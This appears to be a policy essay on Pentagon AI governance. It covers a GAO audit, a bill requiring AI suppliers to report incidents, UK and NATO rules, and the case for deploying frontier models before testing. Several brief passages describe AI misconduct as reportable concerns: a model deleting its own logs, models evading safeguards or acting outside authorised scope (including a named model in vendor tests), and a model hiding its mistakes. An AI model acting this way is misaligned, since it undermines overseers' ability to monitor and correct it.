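Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets. Requirements state what a system must be able to do, so they determine what developers build and what testers check. If a target-recognition system only has to find 95% of tanks, its developers have no formal reason to measure how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts the answer more strongly, reporting that four projects had no requirements that matched the tenets. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage,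 so a few may improve.

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system they were building once it was deployed, so quite possibly nobody will. This is probably the most serious answer for a model that nobody can inspect, because monitoring may be the only way to notice that it has started to fail in a situation the tests missed.

Ten projects show very little about the whole Department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO selected the ten, so they aren't a random sample. Three of the ten teams didn't know whether anyone would monitor their AI. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65% (at 95% confidence), or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 uses.

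The figure of 378 is also a poor measure of frontier model use, because the Department's list mixes frontier models with image classifiers and other older systems. And the list is far too short to have a separate entry for each agent that GenAI.mil's users have built.

GAO's findings about the Department's own offices don't depend on the ten projects. The Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help the whole Department follow the tenets, had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. In practice the division writes guidance and leaves the checking of projects to the armed services and agencies. Four of those bodies told GAO that they had run into problems that more collaboration might have helped with.

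They could have raised these problems in the Department's Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been too busy to organise meetings, partly because it was writing guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they meet. Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan remained unfinished in April 2026.

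The division belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two of the AI office's founding documents were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after it began work, and that its responsibilities were unclear to the rest of the Department. The AI office has since received a charter. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025. The office now comes under Emil Michael, so the responsible-AI staff, like DARPA's researchers, answer to the official who leads the adoption of new commercial models.

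The Department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, and officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Department to carry out older recommendations, including one to define each organisation's responsibilities. Three Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon in September, worried that agencies were putting adoption ahead of governance.

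### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

While the audit concerned the Department's own staff, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, a bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand, deals with suppliers. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI agreements worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions, according to Vincent. The Department's four July 2025 contracts with frontier laboratories would meet that threshold if their maximum values count, but some might not if only money spent counts.

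A covered company would have to tell the Pentagon how it protects its models and who can access their parameters. It would also have to report suspected sabotage, unauthorised access, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. The company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days to report a significant vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that its submissions were still accurate and complete.

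The seven days start only when the company discovers that the problem is "material", or significant. Suppose a developer notices on 1 March that its model sometimes deletes its own logs, and its engineers investigate and decide on 22 March that the problem is material. The report is due on 29 March, four weeks after the first sign. A company needs some time to investigate, because otherwise the Pentagon would receive thousands of reports about harmless oddities, but the company also decides when the investigation is over.

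A duty to report could discourage developers from looking too hard, since a company can't report what it hasn't found. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by also requiring certain tests. The bill provides for guidance to the companies, but following it would be voluntary.

Even so, the bill would clearly improve on the present arrangement, in which the Pentagon may learn about a model's behaviour from a system card or a newspaper. If a model already on a classified network acted outside its authorised scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, the supplier would have to report it within a week of deciding that the problem was material.

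Of the bill's sponsors, Banks says he wants to stop spies and insiders from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand says she wants guardrails on powerful models. Many of the same reports serve both security and safety, which may help the bill win votes from both parties. But it was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it in October, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the Department would have 180 days, until 30 June, to write the regulations.

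### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a single policy for all its AI, from weapons to office software. The policy, JSP 936, is a directive on "dependable" AI published in November 2024. It is mandatory within the ministry but is not an act of Parliament. Responsible AI Senior Officers in the main defence organisations oversee how staff apply it, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) covers their work.

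The British policy differs from the American tenets most clearly on who accepts the risk. A British project team must assess the ethical risks of its system, and the greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. The team must also keep evidence that the system is safe and works as intended for its stated use. A chatbot that summarises intelligence would go through this process even though it isn't a weapon. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and requires realistic testing first. But the tenets don't specify who must accept the risk that a chatbot's summaries are wrong.

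A named person who must sign has a reason to ask for evidence first. But a signature gives little assurance if the evidence is weak, and the Nimrod that crashed in 2006 had a signed safety case. A British officer who signs for a commercial frontier model has the same difficulties with testing and interpretability as an American officer.

NATO adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. They closely resemble the American principles of 2020. NATO wants people to be clearly responsible for each system, and wants each system tested within well-defined uses throughout its life. But the principles don't specify which official must accept the risk or how much testing is enough. Each member state decides both for its own forces, so two allies could use the same model in a joint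 headquarters after very different checks.

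## What is the case for deploying models before they are understood?

American rules and NATO's principles mostly leave officials to decide how much evidence a model needs before troops use it. Pete Hegseth has told American officials that waiting is the bigger risk. He is probably right about much of the office work on GenAI.mil, but the arguments for his view are much weaker for choosing targets.

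### The January 2026 strategy

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum he signed on 9 January, Hegseth writes under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

His main reason is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and the side that learns faster will win. He adds that commercial models improve so quickly that forces can't rely on ones that are months old, which is the reason for the 30-day deadline for new models. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. In a speech a few days later he called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient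 AI Development*.

The strategy covers everything from GenAI.mil to a project that develops agents for the whole process of finding and attacking targets. Hegseth applies the same comparison of risks to all of it. He asks for monthly reports on how fast the main projects deploy, and for measures of how much people use AI and how it affects missions, but not for error rates.

He also doesn't define "alignment", as CNAS points out. The Department's AI office defines it elsewhere as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in their actions. By that definition, a model is imperfectly aligned if it hides its mistakes from its users, but also if it writes memos in the wrong tone, which few people would consider a reason to hold back a useful tool.

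The military may be more cautious in practice than the memorandum is. Emil Michael told a 2026 conference that the military still develops targets more through human-led work, such as studying intelligence reports and satellite images, than through AI, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. "We're not that sophisticated," he said. His account is hard to reconcile with other officials' praise for Maven's role in the Iran war. Michael also declined to discuss the strike on the Iranian school, so he may have had a reason to play down AI's part in targeting.

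### A rival will deploy anyway

The most common argument for speed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China will put frontier models into its armed forces whether or not the United States waits.
2. The side that deploys first will gain a lead that the other can't easily make up.
3. Falling behind would be worse than the accidents that early deployment causes.
4. Therefore the United States should deploy now.

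China wants military AI. In CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, reads out Chinese descriptions of future combat with AI at its core. In October 2025 Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, described how Chinese military and police systems use DeepSeek's models. Much of the public evidence comes from tenders and patents, which show what Chinese units want to buy but little about how well it works.

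Chinese specialists also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare for a study published in 2024. The articles described several technical problems that could hold China back, including the difficulty of trusting systems whose decisions nobody can explain. They predate DeepSeek's best-known models, and their writers don't necessarily decide what the army buys. Still, China faces the same problem as the United States, so it may deploy more slowly than American officials fear, or deploy quickly and have accidents.

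Work said nobody will know for certain whether the United States or China is ahead in AI "until you're in a fight", because satellites could count Soviet bombers but can't show what an algorithm does. In April 2021 he said that a national commission on AI, of which he was vice-chairman, thought the United States was ahead overall. The commission thought the United States led in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China in data, applications and integration, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Michael now puts China six months to a year behind.

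Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If American forces spent three months testing each new model, and Chinese forces used each of theirs immediately, the Americans would still be using models three months ahead. Cutting the tests from three months to one would extend that lead by two months. That would help, but perhaps less than using the models well, which the commission thought China did better. Kane and Chaudhry similarly argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced system first.

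The argument is strongest when the enemy determines how fast defenders must respond. If an attacker's software breaks into one computer every second and defenders need ten minutes to study the first alarm, they lose 600 computers before they make a decision. A defensive agent could well be worth having in that situation, even if it sometimes locks out the wrong user.

In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon extends this reasoning to weapons. It says the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A commander who faces faster Chinese drones needs a faster defence, but the enemy's use of AI doesn't make the commander's own model more accurate. A model that mistakes friendly aircraft for drones may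 do more harm than the enemy does.

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the team defending acceleration argued that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. For a single model, though, the alternative to deploying now is usually deploying the same model two months later, with test results and a list of known weaknesses.

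### People are opaque and make mistakes too

Nobody can directly inspect a targeting officer's reasoning either. Officers, like other people, often explain a decision with reasons that didn't cause it, and they get tired, frightened and bored. Armed forces trust them anyway because of their training and record. Supporters of early deployment conclude that a force should compare the error rates of officers and models. They argue that if a model makes fewer serious mistakes on the same work, refusing to use it because nobody can explain its reasoning will lead to more deaths.

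The human record is poor enough to make the comparison worthwhile. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) describes two American strikes, one in 2015 that hit a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that hit misidentified people and killed 10 civilians, seven of them children.

Robert Work has made the moral version of this argument. In January 2021 he said that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people in battle, and so reduce the casualties and clashes caused by misidentified targets, according to Hot Air's *U.S. has "moral imperative" to develop AI weapons, says panel* (2021). He called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the report of his commission, the NSCAI, describes misidentification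 as the leading cause of inadvertent attacks during combat, so better recognition could save many civilians.

Work was right to call this a hypothesis. Testing it would require error rates for people and for a model on the same targets, and the Pentagon has published neither for Maven. He was also talking about a different kind of AI from frontier models. At the CNAS event in 2020, he said the Department was building narrow systems for specific tasks, which it could test, and was not pursuing general systems that make independent decisions on the battlefield.

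Testers can compare a classifier that only recognises tanks with people doing the same job, but a frontier model does many jobs, and its error rate varies widely between them. On HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but a comparison between AI and people still means little unless it specifies the task.

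The comparison should also cover the whole process. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, told Democracy Now! that targeting systems chain several algorithms together, each with its own flaws. If one algorithm identifies a building, a second matches it to intelligence reports and a third assesses its importance, each independently right 95% of the time, then all three are right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). An officer who gets the building right 90% of the time would do better than the chain, even though each algorithm alone is right more often than the officer.

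Average error rates also don't show how errors are distributed. Suppose 50 headquarters each have an analyst with a 4% chance of mistaking a certain design of grain store for a missile depot. If the analysts err independently, an average of two headquarters will make the mistake, and there is only about a 5% chance that five or more will. If all 50 instead use the same model, which has a 4% chance of having learned this mistake, the average is still two, but there is a 96% chance that no headquarters makes the mistake and a 4% chance that all 50 do, in which case an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it at every headquarters at once.

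People can also share a mistake if they rely on the same records. Faulty historical data appears to have caused the strike on the Iranian school, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, and such data could mislead many analysts. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can send a correction to every headquarters on the same day, although nobody can be sure that the correction works in every case.

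The school strike also suggests a use of AI that would test Work's hypothesis at little risk. A model could read every record and image for each proposed target and flag any that might be a school or a hospital. A false alarm would delay the strike while a person checked. Lauren Spink, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Human reviewers would still have to look for schools themselves, or any school the model missed would have less protection than before.

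### Medicine uses treatments nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged mainly by its accuracy, just as many drugs are judged by whether they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists did not find out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades and still aren't sure why it works. If it is reasonable to take such drugs, the argument goes, it is also reasonable to use a model that works for unknown reasons.

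Knowing a mechanism can even mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave some patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats can lead to sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial of about 1,500 patients, 63 of those who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of those who took a placebo. Comparing deaths revealed the harm without anyone having to know how the drugs caused it.

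London's argument therefore supports trusting a model that has been through the equivalent of drug trials. In those trials, researchers decide beforehand what counts as success, assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and record what happens to everyone. Doctors then report side effects for as long as the drug is in use. The drug stays the same throughout, whereas the Pentagon wants to replace its models within a month of each new release.

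Wars involve many strikes but produce little reliable information about their results. Suppose officers misidentify 2% of targets and a model would misidentify 1%. Researchers would need to check about 2,300 targets chosen by officers and 2,300 chosen by the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, so a large enough comparison was possible in principle. But researchers would have had to find out who was in each building, and the wreckage is often in enemy territory.

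The Pentagon has cut back the office that would help to check a defence official's claim that Maven provides a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine in early 2025, and those who remain say they are not allowed to investigate incidents like the school strike, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. According to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre also scrapped a records database while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its work. Without records of who died and why, nobody can show whether the official's claim is true.

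Other military work gives much better feedback. If a model predicts that a helicopter's gearbox is about to fail, mechanics can open the gearbox and look. The Army could divide 40 supply depots at random into two groups, let a model plan deliveries for one group, and count the shortages in both after three months. For targeting, a force could run a model during exercises without acting on its recommendations, then compare them with the officers' choices and the known answers. These trials would provide the evidence that the comparison with medicine depends on.

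### Forces learn to use a tool only by using it

No laboratory can discover everything soldiers will do with a new tool, or teach them when to trust it. If a force waits until it understands a model, its soldiers may first use the model in a war, when mistakes do the most harm. On this argument, the force should therefore give them the model early.

Work gave two historical examples at the CNAS event. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, the United States rushed TOW anti-tank missiles to Israel. American soldiers trusted the missile, but Israeli troops had never trained with it and used it less than they could have. In the 1920s and 1930s, by contrast, the US Navy experimented with aircraft even though nobody knew what they would be good for and new designs were soon obsolete. When Japan sank much of the American battleship fleet at Pearl Harbor, the Navy had an alternative ready.

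Waiting can also create a deadlock. Work complained that Congress would not pay for large uncrewed ships until the Navy explained how it would use them, but the Navy needed some of the ships to figure that out.

This is probably the best of the four arguments, but it mainly supports practising with the models. The Navy learned about carriers in peacetime exercises, where a bad idea might waste fuel and sometimes destroy aircraft. Work wanted a similar sequence for AI, in which testers would first check the algorithm, operators would then experiment with it in difficult conditions, and troops would train with it until they knew what to expect. Hegseth also wants experiments and rapid feedback from the field, but he has given a board the power to waive testing rules that aren't set by law.

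Quick feedback also misses some errors. A user can tell within minutes whether a model's summary is clear, but may never learn that one sentence in it is false. The people who prepared to board the Chinese ship, for example, learned of the chatbot's error only because officials went back to the original intelligence. If the Department funds projects partly according to how much people use them, it may reward tools that are fast and persuasive. *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, an article in Inkstick, objects that the Department measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, since Hegseth also ordered that effects on missions be measured.

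Rushing deployment can even prevent the learning it is supposed to produce. Kane and Chaudhry warn that if nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. Soldiers who receive an untested model may treat it as the Israelis treated the TOW.

### When is the risk worth taking?

All four arguments depend on how the gains from a model compare with the harm it might do. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. A force should deploy a model for a task when

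B > p × L,

where B is the expected gain over the present method, p is the added chance of a serious failure, and L is the loss if that failure happens.

People also make serious mistakes, so p is only the extra chance of one from using the model. If staff make a serious mistake in 0.5% of cases and a model does so in 2%, p is 1.5%. If the model fails less often than the staff, p is negative, and the rule favours using the model even if it saves no time. Work hypothesises that p will be negative for identifying targets.

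The following figures are invented, and apply to one summary or one strike recommendation.

| | Document summary | Strike recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the present method (B) | $40 | $20,000 |
| Staff's rate of serious failure | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Model's rate of serious failure | between 0.5% and 2% | between 0% and 0.3% |
| Added chance of failure (p) | between 0% and 1.5% | between −0.1% and 0.2% |
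| Loss from one failure (L) | $2,000 | $100 million |
| Expected added loss (p × L) | between $0 and $30 | between −$100,000 and $200,000 |

Testers know only roughly how often the model fails at summaries, but using it for them is still worthwhile. Even at the highest failure rate in their estimated range, the expected loss is $30, less than the $40 worth of time saved.

For strikes, the model has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, so by the 3/n bound its failure rate is at most about 0.3%. This range is much narrower than the one for summaries, but because L is $100 million, even a small uncertainty about p makes a very large difference to expected losses. The tests therefore don't show whether the model would prevent losses worth $100,000 per recommendation or add losses worth $200,000.

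If engineers could read the model as they read the Patriot's code, they could look for the conditions that make it fail and narrow the range for p. Because a frontier model is opaque, they depend mostly on trials. In this example, the benefit would cover the risk if testers could show that the model's failure rate was at most 0.12%. That would put p at no more than 0.02% and the expected loss at no more than $20,000 (0.02% of $100 million). Showing this would take about 2,500 trials without a failure. Nobody would need to understand the model, but the trials would have to resemble the next war closely.

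The rule also gives the cost of delay. If staff write a million summaries a week, waiting nine weeks for more tests costs between $90 million and $360 million, so for this work Hegseth is right about the risk of moving too slowly. If the force also makes 100 strike recommendations a day, the same wait would forgo $126 million in benefits, a little more than the loss from one wrong strike. Deploying immediately could add about 13 wrong strikes or prevent about six, and nobody would know which to expect. A force under missile attack would value speed far more, so B would rise and the answer could change.

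The result depends heavily on whose losses officials count. If they count only a wasted missile, worth perhaps $2 million, the worst expected loss per strike falls from $200,000 to $4,000, and the rule approves the same model immediately because it no longer places any value on the people the model might kill. Many people would also object to putting any price on those lives, and say some strikes are wrong whatever the benefit.

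An average is also a poor guide to disasters. Fifty headquarters that share one faulty model may each strike the wrong building on the same night, which could do far more damage to an alliance than 50 mistakes spread over two years. For advice on nuclear weapons, L is so large that p × L is mostly a guess. A force needs an upper limit on such risks in addition to the rule.

Making errors reversible reduces the harm they do. If each sentence of a summary links to the report behind it, a doubtful reader can check the source before acting, and a mistake may waste only a few minutes. A wrong strike can't be undone, so the force has to make such errors less likely, which is harder when nobody can explain the model.

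### Deployment by tiers of risk

A force could take a middle course between deploying everything now and waiting for full understanding, by demanding more evidence as L rises and errors become harder to reverse. Staff could use a chatbot to format memos after a security check and a short test. A model that plans fuel deliveries might first have to beat the present method in a trial like the one with 40 depots. One that recommends targets would run in the background until it had matched experienced officers on thousands of realistic cases and independent testers had tried to make it fail. On the evidence available today, the force would not let a model launch a strike by itself or advise on nuclear use.

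War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* supports part of this approach. It urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements to reserve for people, before they fully integrate AI into targeting. It also argues that human oversight in its present form can't work at machine speed, so governments will have to redesign it. An agreement made in peacetime would be easier to keep than one improvised during a war, when saving time seems more valuable.

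An output's tier has to depend on how the output is used, because a harmless task can lead to a dangerous one. A summary written for a weekly briefing might start in the lowest tier and become the reason for a raid days later. Someone would then have to check it to the higher standard, which they can do only if it is still labeled as AI-written.

Someone also has to assign the tiers, and a project leader whose monthly report measures speed has a reason to label a targeting tool an information tool. President Trump's June memorandum says contracts must require AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. But Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum names no office to do this work and directs no money to it. An office that doesn't answer to the people in charge of adoption would be better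 placed to assign the tiers.

### Is reliability itself the military advantage?

CNAS calls the strategy's urgency appropriate but argues that alignment will only become more important. In its view, the main limit on military use of AI so far has been what models can do, but as they improve, it will increasingly be trust. It expects the "decisive edge" to belong to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

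Suppose a model saves an analyst 60 minutes on an assessment, but the analyst distrusts it and spends 50 minutes checking the result. The net saving is only 10 minutes. If good evidence showed that only one assessment in ten needed a full check, the average check would take 5 minutes and the net saving would rise to 55. A slightly older model with that evidence would save more than five times as much time as a new one without it, unless the new one was far better at the work.

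The war in Ukraine is the best evidence against making reliability the decisive factor. Ukraine expects to build 8 to 10 million drones this year, compared with an American stockpile of about 500,000, and Michael admits that drone warfare there caught the United States "flat-footed". Many of these drones miss or lose their signal, and Ukraine improved them by using them. Speed and numbers evidently can matter more than reliability when a failure means losing one cheap drone and launching another, but a command that boards a Chinese ship because of a false report can't start again in the same way.
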